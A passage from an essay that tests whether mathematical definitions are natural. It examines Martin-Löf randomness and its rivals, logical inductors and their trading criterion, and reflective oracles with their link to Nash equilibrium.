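These approaches define the same sequences, provided the right class of gamblers is allowed. At fair odds, the probability of ever multiplying one's capital by 2ⁿ is at most 2⁻ⁿ, so the sets of sequences on which a gambler does this, one for each n, form a test. If a set of strings has total probability 2⁻²ⁿ, there are enough codes to give each string one that is n digits shorter than itself, so a sequence that fails a test is compressible. In the other direction, the strings that a program can shorten by more than n digits have a total probability below 2⁻ⁿ, so a compressible sequence fails a test.

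The agreement extends beyond coin tosses. *Algorithmic Randomness in Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2019) defines randomness in terms of betting for processes that jump between states at random times, such as networks of chemical reactions, and proves this definition equivalent to ones based on measure theory and program length. According to *Randomness* (2015), some specialists hold that Martin-Löf's definition captures the true notion of randomness and call this claim the Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis, by analogy with the Church–Turing thesis.

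But the result depends on which gamblers are allowed. Matching Martin-Löf's definition requires including gamblers whose capital no program can calculate exactly, as long as a program can produce ever better estimates of it from below. Claus-Peter Schnorr objected in 1971 that nobody could actually follow such a strategy. Requiring the gambler's capital to be computable gives computable randomness. Requiring it also to grow fast enough to exceed a computable benchmark infinitely often gives Schnorr randomness. Allowing fewer gamblers makes more sequences count as random. Every Martin-Löf random sequence is computably random, and every computably random sequence is Schnorr random, but neither converse holds. Definitions of rational belief based on trading also require choosing which bettors to allow.

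These rivals have equivalent definitions of their own. In 2004 Downey and Griffiths characterised Schnorr randomness by incompressibility, using only machines whose probability of halting is a computable number. The equivalence of betting, testing and compression therefore can't single out Martin-Löf's definition, because a similar equivalence holds when all three approaches are changed together.

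Porter (2016) argues in *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* that we should reject all such analogues. He also rejects the standard behind them, that a definition of randomness succeeds if it captures the intuitive conception. He would rather ask whether a definition captures what he calls a notion of almost everywhere typicality.

Many classical theorems hold "almost everywhere", meaning that the exceptions have total probability zero. For example, a function that never decreases has a derivative at almost every point. For each such theorem, one can ask which points are never exceptions when the functions are computable. Brattka, Miller and Nies showed that for non-decreasing functions the answer is exactly the computably random points. For functions of bounded variation, which are differences of two non-decreasing functions, the answer is exactly the Martin-Löf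 random points. Schnorr randomness corresponds to another theorem, about recovering a function from its averages over small intervals. By this standard, there need not be one best notion of randomness, because different theorems correspond to different notions.

Porter returned to the subject in *The Equivalence of Definitions of Algorithmic Randomness* (2021). According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he denies that the equivalence of several definitions is evidence that they capture the intuitive conception of randomness. He treats the equivalences as cases of a general pattern, "schematic equivalence", which unifies the many definitions.

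Franklin (2021), in *A Church-Turing Thesis for Randomness?*, grants that reasonable formalisations converge on Martin-Löf's sequences, but doubts that the field will agree on a thesis. She considers three properties one would like random sequences to have and finds that Martin-Löf's sequences don't necessarily have them to a greater degree than other kinds do. One difficulty is whether a random sequence should carry useful information. Chaitin's number Ω is the probability that a universal program halts when its input comes from coin tosses. Its digits are Martin-Löf random, but the first n of them determine which programs of up to n digits halt, and stricter definitions of randomness exclude Ω.

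Porter's argument is convincing against the claim that one definition captures randomness, but it does little to weaken the case for naturalness. Martin-Löf's definition is still robust, and so are its rivals. Separate definitions of computability led to one class with no reasonable larger competitor, whereas separate definitions of randomness led to several stable classes, and researchers have to choose among them according to the problem. Someone who finds that a definition has many equivalents should therefore also ask whether a slightly different definition has just as many.

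### Shared training and near-matches

Researchers who have never met may still try the same structures first because they learned from the same textbooks. Suppose that one of the 20 candidates in the earlier calculation is so familiar that each researcher who doesn't find a natural definition picks that candidate 40% of the time and otherwise picks equally among the rest. The probability that they agree then rises from 0.05 to about 0.18 if no natural definition exists, but only to 0.29 if one does. The ratio of the second probability to the first drops from about five to 1.6.

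Nobody can completely remove this discount for shared bias, because all mathematicians have human brains and much the same early education. Corfield names Doron Zeilberger and David Ruelle among those who doubt that it is so important when mathematicians arrive at the same ideas. Letters, dates and citations can at least show who had read what, as they do for Church and Turing's work in 1936. Mathematicians who start from different questions are also less likely to share a bias than those who refine each other's drafts. Church worked with substitution rules, while Turing analysed human calculators.

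Another problem is that people tend to count near-matches as matches. Martin-Löf randomness, computable randomness and Schnorr randomness could all be summed up as "no betting strategy wins", and a reader of that summary would think that three people had found the same definition. Examples wouldn't reveal the mistake, because an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses is random in all three senses with probability 1. Suppose a loose standard gives two researchers a 25% chance of seeming to agree whenever they have not both found the natural definition. The probability of apparent agreement is then 0.44 if a natural definition exists and 0.25 if none does. Apparent agreement is only 1.75 times as likely in the first case, which is why the test requires a proof of equivalence.

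Definitions proved equivalent in one setting may not be equivalent in another. The two definitions of "prime", for example, agree on the positive whole numbers but not in some larger number systems. Researchers can learn more about equivalent definitions by checking whether they still agree in a new setting, as the work on chemical reaction networks did for randomness.

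## Logical inductors under the four tests

Logical inductors are meant to determine how confident someone should be in a mathematical statement that nobody has proved or refuted, a question that probability theory leaves open. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give the example of the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, they were tempted to become more confident in the conjecture, but they had no principled way to decide how much more.

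The ordinary laws of probability don't allow for uncertainty about mathematical facts that nobody has worked out. If A implies B, they require B to be at least as probable as A. Let B be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If B is true, every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2", so anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of a digit they have never calculated. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed enforcing the rule only once somebody has proved the implication, but this leaves open what to believe before then.

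### The trading criterion

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by arguing that anyone who breaks them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. This standard is too strict for mathematics, because a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the bettor doesn't can construct a Dutch book. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require only that no efficient betting strategy can win without limit, and they make this exact with five definitions.

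- A deductive process is a program that lists more proved sentences each day and never withdraws one. Dₙ is the list on day n. In the standard example, it contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters.
- A market is a program that gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1 dollar on each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75%.
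- A trader is a rule that determines how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell each day. The quantities may depend on all the prices so far, including that day's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price can't cause a jump in the quantity. A trader is efficient if a program can write out its strategy for day n in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n.
- A plausible world on day n is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. It may contain contradictions that the deductive process has not yet exposed.
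- A trader exploits a market if its net worth, calculated for every day and every world plausible on that day, has a lower limit but no upper limit.

A market is a logical inductor over a deductive process if no efficient trader exploits it.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. The deductive process lists the sentence on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, which it would lose in a world where the sentence is false. From day 10 no such world is plausible, and each share is worth 50 cents more than the trader paid. The trader's net worth is $50 on day 100 and grows by 50 cents a day, so it exploits the market.

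A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose it buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 shares of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If the deductive process later lists "A or B", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, explain why the definition needs plausible worlds. If a market paid out only when someone proved a sentence, its prices would predict whether the sentence is provable, not whether it is true. If neither a sentence nor its negation were provable, both prices could be 0. With plausible worlds, the sum of the two prices must approach 1.

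### How a fixed point sets the prices

The prices must prevent traders from making unlimited profit, but the trades depend on the prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy. Otherwise it is false and they should sell. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, it would profit at any price.

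The continuity condition removes this obstacle. Suppose a trader buys T(p) shares of a single sentence at price p, where a negative number means selling. Now adjust the price by replacing p with p + T(p), and cut the result off at 0 and 1. A fixed point of this adjustment is a price that it leaves unchanged, and there are three ways for this to happen:

- T(p) = 0, so the trader doesn't trade.
- The price is 1 and the trader buys. It pays $1 for something that can't be worth more than $1.
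- The price is 0 and the trader sells. It receives nothing for something that can't be worth less than nothing.

The trader cannot gain in any world in any of these cases. For instance, if one trader buys 0.7 − p shares and another buys 2(0.4 − p), together they buy 1.5 − 3p, which is zero at a price of 50 cents. At that price the first buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2. If the sentence is true, the first gains 10 cents and the second loses 10 cents, so together they gain nothing.

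With several sentences, a trader's demand for one may depend on the prices of the others. The possible price lists then form a cube with one dimension for each sentence. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, every continuous function from such a cube to itself has a fixed point, and the same reasoning shows that the trader can't gain at the prices at that point. The exact fixed point may include irrational prices, so the algorithm searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader can't gain more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. The trader's total gain therefore stays below $1.

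Garrabrant and colleagues combine all efficient traders into a single "trading firm". They list the traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. Simply adding up the trades would not work, because one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited gains. So for each trader, numbered k, and each whole-dollar budget b, they scale the trades down whenever the trader might lose more than b. They then multiply the trades by 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾ and add everything up. The firm can never lose more than $2, the sum of b × 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾ over all k and b. If any efficient trader exploited the market, the firm would too, but the prices keep the firm's gain below $1.

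This argument also limits how much a single trader can win. Since the other traders lose at most $2 and the firm gains at most $1, trader k with budget b can win at most 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. For trader 100 with a budget of $1, that is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars. A logical inductor may therefore misprice sentences for an extremely long time before the guarantee has any effect.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the work was done, called the algorithm computable but inefficient in its announcement, *New paper* (2016). *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) restated the criterion and described its consequences as desirable properties of "bounded reasoners". But the construction requires only the traders to be efficient. To avoid being exploited, the market simulates more and more traders and finds its prices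 by brute force.

### What the one criterion unifies

Researchers on this problem had not agreed on what a solution would look like, so they listed properties that a good reasoner should have. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 of them. They designed their algorithm to meet only two, that a program can carry it out and that nobody can exploit it in practice, and proved that ten more follow from these. The table summarises the consequences, which hold for every logical inductor over a consistent theory. The last five rows also require that the theory be able to describe computations.

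| Subject | What follows from the criterion |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Every price settles, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with 1 for theorems and 0 for refutable sentences. |
| Timely learning | If a program can quickly list a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1. |
| Calibration | If the proportion of true sentences among those priced near 80% settles down, it settles near 80%. |
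| Statistical patterns | If nobody can efficiently predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" on day n approaches 10%. |
| Logical relationships | If exactly one sentence in each group is true, the group's prices approach a sum of 1, even before anyone knows which is true. |
| Non-dogmatism | If a sentence is neither provable nor refutable, its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. |
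| Conditionals | Dividing the price of "A and B" by the price of B, capped at 1, gives a logical inductor for the theory with B added. |
| Expectations | The expected value of an uncertain quantity behaves much as in ordinary probability theory. |
| Consistency | The price of "no contradiction has a proof of f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1, however fast the computable function f grows. |
| Halting | If a program can quickly list programs that all halt, the price of "the nth one halts" approaches 1. |
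| Introspection | Prices of sentences about the market's own current prices become accurate. |
| Self-trust | Today's price approaches today's expectation of the future price. |

A definition could also cover these cases by calling a reasoner "good" if it has all twelve properties, but this would be as gerrymandered as Corfield's "cubeprime". The trading criterion mentions none of the properties, and it settles cases that it has no special clause for, such as self-reference. For example, if each sentence in a sequence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents, the prices approach 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side they will fall on.

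The criterion unifies so many requirements partly because it rules out profit for every efficient trader. Anyone can express a requirement on prices as a trader who profits when the market violates it, so a ban on profitable traders automatically includes a long list of requirements. The unification is still more than a collection of demands, because there is a computable market that resists every efficient trader. This is a substantial result, since a ban this broad is usually impossible to satisfy. For example, no program can meet de Finetti's original standard for all of arithmetic, because it would have to recognise every theorem.

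The definition's breadth is also a drawback, because it admits very strange markets. Changes on finitely many days don't matter, so someone could set every price to 0 on day 23 and still have a logical inductor. Odd instances did not count against groupoids, which mathematicians use to study structure in general, but they matter more for a definition that is supposed to describe good reasoning, because anyone who relies on the prices does so on a particular day.

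### Why theorems become expensive before anyone proves them

The proof of timely learning shows whether the criterion explains its consequences. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers all inputs at once. For each n, let φₙ be the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Each φₙ is easy to write down, and it is a theorem because running the program on n proves it, though the run may take longer than the age of the universe.

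Now suppose that the price of φₙ on day n falls below 90 cents infinitely often. A trader can then follow three steps.

1. Wait for a day a on which φₐ costs less than 90 cents, and buy one share.
2. Hold the share until the deductive process has established φₐ, so that the share is worth $1 in every plausible world.
3. Return to step 1.

The trader gains more than 10 cents in each round and never has more than 90 cents at risk. If there were infinitely many rounds, its net worth would have no upper limit and it would exploit the market, which contradicts the criterion. The price therefore falls below 90 cents only finitely often. The same argument works for every price below $1, so the price approaches $1.

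The trader can't start buying abruptly at 90 cents, so it buys a fraction of a share that grows smoothly as the price falls. It also has to work quickly each day, so it runs the deductive process in the background and may detect a proof somewhat late. Neither change affects the result.

The proof explains why prices can outpace deduction. It requires that a program can list the sentences quickly and that each has a proof, but those proofs can be any length. A proof that takes 10¹⁰⁰ days postpones the profit without reducing it, because the market charges no interest. The definition thus implicitly assumes that delay doesn't matter. But a person who needs to know by Friday whether a program is safe can't wait indefinitely, and the theorem's proof puts no limit on how many low prices will occur before prices rise.

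Other rows of the table are proved with similar traders. If a price kept moving between 40 and 50 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. If exactly one of three sentences is true but their prices add up to 90 cents, a trader could buy one share of each for a guaranteed profit of 10 cents. If the price of an unrefutable sentence fell towards 0, a trader could spend 50 cents when the price fell below ½, 25 cents when it fell below ¼, and so on. It would spend at most $1 and collect an unlimited number of shares, each worth $1 in some plausible world.

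These proofs do well by Steiner's standard of generalisability, because changing the sentences and the trade yields a new theorem. They also fit Kitcher's account, since one pattern of argument covers many conclusions. They differ from the proof that "nicely convergent" sequences have continuous limits, where the definition already contained the conclusion. But because they argue by contradiction over infinitely many days, they explain only why a pattern must eventually appear in the prices, not why it should appear on any particular day.

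### Gaifman's condition, Demski's prior and the Benford test

The tests are more useful if they also separate logical inductors from rival proposals. The oldest rival is Haim Gaifman's 1964 condition. Under this condition, a reasoner's confidence in a universal statement, "for every x, ψ(x)", should approach certainty as the examples they have seen come to cover all cases. This seems an obvious requirement for a reasoner who learns from examples.

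Garrabrant and colleagues report that no computable method can satisfy Gaifman's condition and also have coherent beliefs in the limit. The conflict arises in arithmetic, and the argument begins with universal statements whose instances can be checked by computation. If such a statement is true, all its instances are provable, so by Gaifman's condition its limiting probability is 1. If it is false, it has a counterexample, so its limiting probability is 0.

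Now consider statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that ψ(x, y)", again with ψ checkable. If such a statement is true, each instance can be proved by exhibiting the right y, and the whole statement gets probability 1. If it is false, some x has no such y. That is a true universal statement of the simpler kind, so it has probability 1, and the original statement has probability 0. The limiting probabilities would therefore answer every such question correctly, and a computable method for approaching them would give a program whose guesses eventually settle on the right answer. But "this program halts on every input" has this form, and computability theory shows that no program's guesses can settle correctly on all such questions.

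In 2013 Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved a stronger result that assumes only a very weak form of coherence but also requires non-dogmatism. The probability distribution that Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed that year satisfies Gaifman's condition, so no program can approximate it. Logical inductors satisfy only a weaker version of the condition. If every instance of a universal statement is checkable and true, then for any computable f the price of "there is no counterexample below f(n)" approaches 1 as n grows, but the price of the universal statement itself may stay below 1.

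The tests don't determine which property is more natural. Gaifman's condition matches intuition better, but it leads to definitions that nobody can approximate. In Carnap's terms, similarity conflicts with fruitfulness, and preferring logical inductors means putting fruitfulness first.

The tests separate the other rivals more clearly. Demski's 2012 prior builds a theory at random by adding sentences one at a time, with simpler ones more likely, and skipping any that contradict those already chosen. It has a computable approximation and is coherent in the limit. Logical inductors are also coherent in the limit, but they have guarantees about the prices of sentences long before anyone proves them. Reaching the right limit is not much of an achievement by itself. A method that gives every sentence probability 0 and raises it to 1 when a proof appears will eventually give every theorem the right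 probability, without any foresight.

The Benford test isolates one kind of foresight. Many rapidly growing sequences have a first digit of 1 in about 30.1% of cases, the frequency that Benford's law predicts. An algorithm passes the test if its probability for "the nth number starts with 1" approaches this figure whenever no feasible method does better. Another proposal of the same period, inductive coherence, has three requirements:

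- The probability of a contradiction approaches 0.
- Probabilities converge along any efficiently listed sequence in which each sentence implies the next.
- For efficiently listed triples in which exactly one sentence must be true, the three probabilities approach a sum of 1.

Logical inductors meet all three requirements and have the statistical property behind the Benford test. Each earlier definition captured a fragment, and the trading criterion includes them as special cases, which is a good reason to prefer it. This is weaker evidence than Artin's law gave for the Legendre symbol, because several people at MIRI worked on both the fragments and the criterion and knew what it had to include.

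### The limiting prices and the repaired criterion

The tests are less effective at separating the criterion from its close variants, and one variant matters because of an objection raised in online discussion. Over time, a logical inductor's prices approach limiting prices that obey the laws of probability exactly. A market that uses these limiting prices from the start is not a logical inductor, even though its prices are better.

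Part of the reason is that a market has to be computable, and limiting prices for Peano arithmetic are not. A program that could calculate them would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do. Even without the computability requirement, some trader can make unlimited gains against the fixed prices.

This is possible because a trader can exploit a market without profiting on average, as long as its gains are unlimited in some plausible world. Suppose the theory implies nothing about the sentences c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, and a market permanently prices them like independent tosses of a fair coin. These prices are coherent. On day n, a trader buys one share of "c₁ to cₙ are all true" for 2⁻ⁿ dollars. It never spends more than $1 in total, but in the world where all the sentences are true, its shares are worth n dollars after n days, so it exploits the market.

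This trader cannot defeat the limiting prices of a logical inductor, because the limiting prices of such conjunctions stay above some positive number. According to the objection, another trader can defeat them.

A defender found the result puzzling but not damning, and described an unpublished variant of the criterion that accepts constant prices. The variant is weaker, so in general it admits more markets. But the defender recalled a theorem, largely due to Sam Eisenstat, about methods that work from whatever a deductive process has listed so far. If such a method meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process, it also meets the original one for every deductive process. On this view, the 2016 definition should have required success for every deductive process. Someone who has to succeed for only one can set prices using advance knowledge of what it will list, instead of learning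 from what it has listed.

The repair requires no change to the algorithm, because the 2016 construction takes the deductive process as an input and already works for every such process. It also brings the definition closer to what people wanted, a reasoner that learns. If the theorem is right, it is mild evidence of naturalness, since two criteria that differ for a single deductive process coincide when applied to all of them. But the theorem comes from a forum comment that hedged the technical assumptions, so it deserves much less weight than a published proof.

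The limit on traders' running time is also open to choice. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time because polynomials combine conveniently, but they say their framework doesn't depend on it. Allowing only traders that run in about n² steps would give weaker inductors that run faster. Each limit gives its own class of logical inductors, much as each choice of permitted gamblers gives its own notion of randomness. The tests of unification and explanation don't favour any one class, because the same style of proof works for each.

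### Who has used the definition

Later work has mostly adapted the idea to new problems. In 2017 Vanessa Kosoy, who was associated with MIRI, used similar methods to forecast sequences with incomplete models, which are hypotheses that describe only part of a sequence, such as "every digit in an even place is 0". The forecasts come to agree with every true hypothesis on the forecaster's list, even if none of them describes the whole sequence.

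Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach from belief to choice in their 2023 theory of bounded inductive rationality. Their theory replaces traders with hypotheses, which recommend options and promise rewards. A rational agent tests each hypothesis infinitely often and follows those whose recommendations yield the promised rewards. This addresses a gap that Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged in their own algorithm, which doesn't make decisions, including about what to think about.

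Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, computer scientists at the University of Warwick, provide a more independent judgement. They call logical induction the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty, and then give three reasons for building something else:

- It ignores the structure of "for every" and "there is", so it doesn't relate the price of "there is an x such that P(x)" to the prices of the instances as probability theory would.
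- It depends on a particular formal theory, and doesn't explain why anyone should trust that theory. They would like the answer to be that the theory makes money on the market.
- It doesn't extend easily beyond formal logic to questions about the world.

The first reason is related to the loss of Gaifman's condition, so any computable alternative will also have to give something up. Garrabrant and colleagues have a partial answer to the second. A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic eventually assigns high probability to the claim that a stronger theory, such as standard set theory, has no short proof of a contradiction, if that theory is consistent. But the deductive process still relies on a theory chosen in advance.

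Their alternative replaces the plausible worlds with a game. The owner of a share in "there is an x such that P(x)" may exchange it for a share in "P(x) holds for at least one x on this list", where the owner chooses the finite list. The owner of a share in "for every x, P(x)" must accept an exchange for a share in "P(x) holds for every x on this list", where an opponent chooses the list. Eventually the players reach a sentence that anyone can check, and the share pays $1 if that sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

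They show that a simpler scheme, which prices a statement about all numbers by checking it for numbers up to t and letting t grow, fails. For example, the statement "there is an x that is at least as large as every y" is false, but it is always true for numbers up to t, because x = t works. More generally, they prove that no computable scheme of payments can converge to the truth for all sentences with four or more alternating layers of "for every" and "there is".

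Their market, like Garrabrant and colleagues', has polynomial-time programs as traders. They kept the definition's competition among efficient traders but discarded the part that makes it about provability in a theory, so they used the idea more than the definition.

In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to tell whether AI systems are safe, proposed looking instead for a heuristic estimator. This is a procedure that takes a mathematical statement and informal arguments about it, and returns an estimate that it revises as people supply more arguments. A typical argument assumes that two quantities are independent until someone points out a connection between them. A logical inductor's price, by contrast, reflects the records of a huge number of traders and comes with no argument that a person could inspect or challenge.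 Someone trying to understand why a neural network behaves as it does needs such an argument as well as an estimate.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reported a very positive review of the logical induction work from a machine learning researcher it considered outstanding. It gave the review as one reason for a larger grant to MIRI, although it remained sceptical about the value of MIRI's research, based on the balance of its technical advisers' opinions. One favourable review is useful evidence that the work has mathematical merit, because the reviewer did not belong to the group that produced it. But the review is a judgement about what the definition might lead to, and most of the people who have since built on the definition already worked on closely related questions.

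### Defensive forecasting and deterministic calibration

The case for rediscovery rests on work about forecasting that predates logical inductors by more than a decade. A forecaster who announces the probability of rain each day is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and similarly for every other figure. In the 1980s statisticians noticed that an adversary can make any forecaster who uses a fixed rule miscalibrated, by making it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast below 50% is then too low, and every other forecast is too high. A sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents poses the same difficulty.

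In 2004 Sham Kakade and Dean Foster found a fixed rule that succeeds under a slightly weaker standard. They replaced sharp categories, such as "all forecasts below 50%", with weights that change continuously with the forecast. A forecaster who stays very close to 50% then passes, because no continuous test can separate forecasts just above 50% from those just below. Their rule picks each forecast by finding an approximate fixed point. Garrabrant and colleagues also use continuous weights in their calibration results, replacing a sharp threshold with one that rises gradually from 0 to 1.

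Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer published defensive forecasting in 2005. It belongs to an approach to probability in which a "sceptic" tests a forecaster by betting against the forecasts. The forecasts fail if the sceptic becomes infinitely rich without ever risking bankruptcy, which is very close to exploitation. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer proved that if the sceptic's strategy is continuous, the forecaster can always choose a probability at which the sceptic's capital doesn't grow. Their proof for a yes-or-no event is the fixed point argument for a single sentence. The forecaster chooses a probability at which the sceptic bets nothing. If there is none, the sceptic always bets on the same side, and the forecaster announces 1 or 0 accordingly.

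*Logical Induction* doesn't mention either result in its discussion of related work. It traces the market idea to Ramsey, de Finetti and the prediction markets that Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock used as a learning algorithm in 2012. The omission suggests that Garrabrant and colleagues reached the method separately, but doesn't prove it. All three groups also drew on the tradition of defining probability through betting, and Brouwer's theorem is the standard tool for proving that equilibrium prices exist. People with this background had few other approaches to try, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

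The agreement also concerns the method more than the definition. In defensive forecasting, the outcome of each bet becomes known before the next forecast. But a market in mathematical sentences may wait arbitrarily long for a proof, and some sentences will never be proved or refuted. To value shares in the meantime, Garrabrant and colleagues needed the plausible worlds, which have no counterpart in the earlier work. No one appears to have proved that a definition reached from another direction picks out the same markets, as Turing did for computability. The earlier results therefore support the use of continuous bettors and fixed points, but not the treatment of unsettled sentences, which Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh replaced.

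## Reflective oracles under the four tests

A logical inductor can price sentences about its own prices because a fixed point keeps those prices consistent. Reflective oracles address a similar circularity, which arises when programs try to predict one another. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduces the problem with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ.

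Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If each program runs the other to find out what it will choose, neither finishes. A better method of prediction wouldn't help. If the first program chooses heads and the second predicts this, the second chooses tails. If the first predicts that, it chooses tails, which contradicts the assumption that it chose heads. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program eventually stops, doesn't solve the problem, because a player with the device could predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other programs that use the device.

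Game theorists avoid the circle by letting players choose probabilities. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, in which both players choose heads with probability ½. But this solution treats players as a special kind of object, because a game's description has to list them. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted an agent to be able to treat other agents as an ordinary part of its surroundings, like rocks or clouds.

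### The two conditions

A reflective oracle takes a program M and a rational number p between 0 and 1, and answers 1 or 0. M may flip coins, and it may query the same oracle. If M is certain to stop and output 0 or 1, the oracle must meet two conditions:

- if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1;
- if M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds, and it draws a fresh answer for each query.

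The freedom at the threshold prevents a contradiction. Let D be a program that queries the oracle about D itself with p = ½ and outputs the opposite of the answer. If x is the probability that the oracle answers 1, D outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

- If x is less than ½, D outputs 1 more than half the time, so the first condition requires x to be 1.
- If x is more than ½, D outputs 1 less than half the time, so the second condition requires x to be 0.
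- If x is ½, D outputs 1 exactly half the time, and neither condition applies.

Every reflective oracle therefore answers this query with a fair coin flip. If D used a threshold of 0.7 instead, it would output 1 exactly 70% of the time, by the same reasoning.

Programs that may run forever need a further rule. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5. For thresholds in between, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) lets the oracle answer 1 with any probability. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) instead requires a single number q between 0.3 and 0.5, with the answer 1 below q and 0 above it. This in effect divides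 the 20% probability of never stopping between the two outputs.

An argument by Leike and colleagues shows that no program can be a reflective oracle. Suppose a program could calculate, to within ⅓, the probability that the oracle answers 1 to any query. Let D′ calculate this probability for the query about D′ itself with p = ½, and output 0 if the result is above ½ and 1 otherwise. Unlike D, D′ is deterministic, so the oracle must answer its query with certainty. An estimate within ⅓ is accurate enough to identify that answer, so D′ outputs the opposite and the oracle violates its conditions. D avoids this contradiction because it receives only a random answer, not its probability.

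### Matching pennies and Nash equilibrium

Fallenstein and colleagues build an agent that chooses between two actions, 0 and 1. They score outcomes between 0 and 1 and write a program E that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, where u₀ and u₁ are the scores that would follow from actions 0 and 1. This probability is above ½ exactly when action 1 has the higher expected score. The agent queries the oracle about E with p = ½ and takes the action that matches the answer. For example, suppose action 0 earns $20, which scores 1, and action 1 earns $15, which scores 0.75. E then outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20.

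The agent makes one query and stops, without simulating its surroundings, so other programs can safely include it in their own simulations. An agent with more than two actions compares them two at a time.

Suppose two such agents play matching pennies, with heads as action 1, and the first player chooses heads with probability a and the second with probability b. The first player's expected winnings are b for heads and 1 − b for tails, so its program E₁ outputs 1 with probability (b − (1 − b) + 1)/2 = b. The second player's program E₂ outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

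If b were above ½, the oracle would make the first player choose heads for certain. E₂ would then never output 1, and the second player would always choose tails, which contradicts the assumption. A value of b below ½ leads to a similar contradiction, so b is ½, which requires a to be ½ too. E₁ behaves like the second player and E₂ does the opposite of the first, so the game splits the self-contradicting program D between two agents.

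The result holds for any finite number of players with two actions each. Their strategies form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets its two conditions on their queries, and for every equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it.

Fallenstein and colleagues also went from equilibria to oracles. Given a finite list of queries whose programs query only one another, with a limit on how often, they construct a game whose equilibria supply suitable answers. For D the game has three players:

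- The main player's probability of playing 1 stands for x, the probability that the oracle answers 1. It earns 0.5 for playing 0. For playing 1, it earns 1 if the copy player plays 0, and nothing otherwise.
- The copy player and an auxiliary player play a variant of matching pennies, whose payoffs force the copy player to play 1 with the same probability as the main player.

In equilibrium, the main player expects a payoff of 1 − x for playing 1 and ½ for playing 0, and these are equal only when x is ½. The copy player is necessary because the main player's payoff has to depend on its probability of playing 1, which a single choice doesn't reveal.

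These results are good evidence of unification. The definition of a reflective oracle does not mention games, players or payoffs, yet one oracle covers single agents and every such game at once, and going from one agent to several needs no extra clause. But Fallenstein wrote when introducing the idea that its main inspirations were mixed strategies from game theory and Christiano's earlier work on probability in logic. As with Artin's law and quadratic reciprocity, people designed the definition with a particular case in mind and then recovered that case.

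### Whether the proof explains equilibrium

The proof that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium is very short and consists mostly of translating one condition into another. In an equilibrium, players give positive probability only to their best actions, and may mix in any proportion when actions tie. The oracle's conditions on E impose exactly this. Every choice is equally good against an opponent who chooses heads with probability ½, and the explanation for why a rational player would also choose heads with probability exactly ½ is the familiar one that no other pair of probabilities is consistent.

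The proof that reflective oracles exist also uses Kakutani's fixed point theorem, which John Nash used in 1950 to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. The definition therefore assumes a consistent solution for all programs at once, and the equilibrium in the theorem about games is one part of that solution. As an explanation of why players end up in equilibrium, the theorem comes close to the proof about "nicely convergent" sequences, in which the definition already contained the conclusion.

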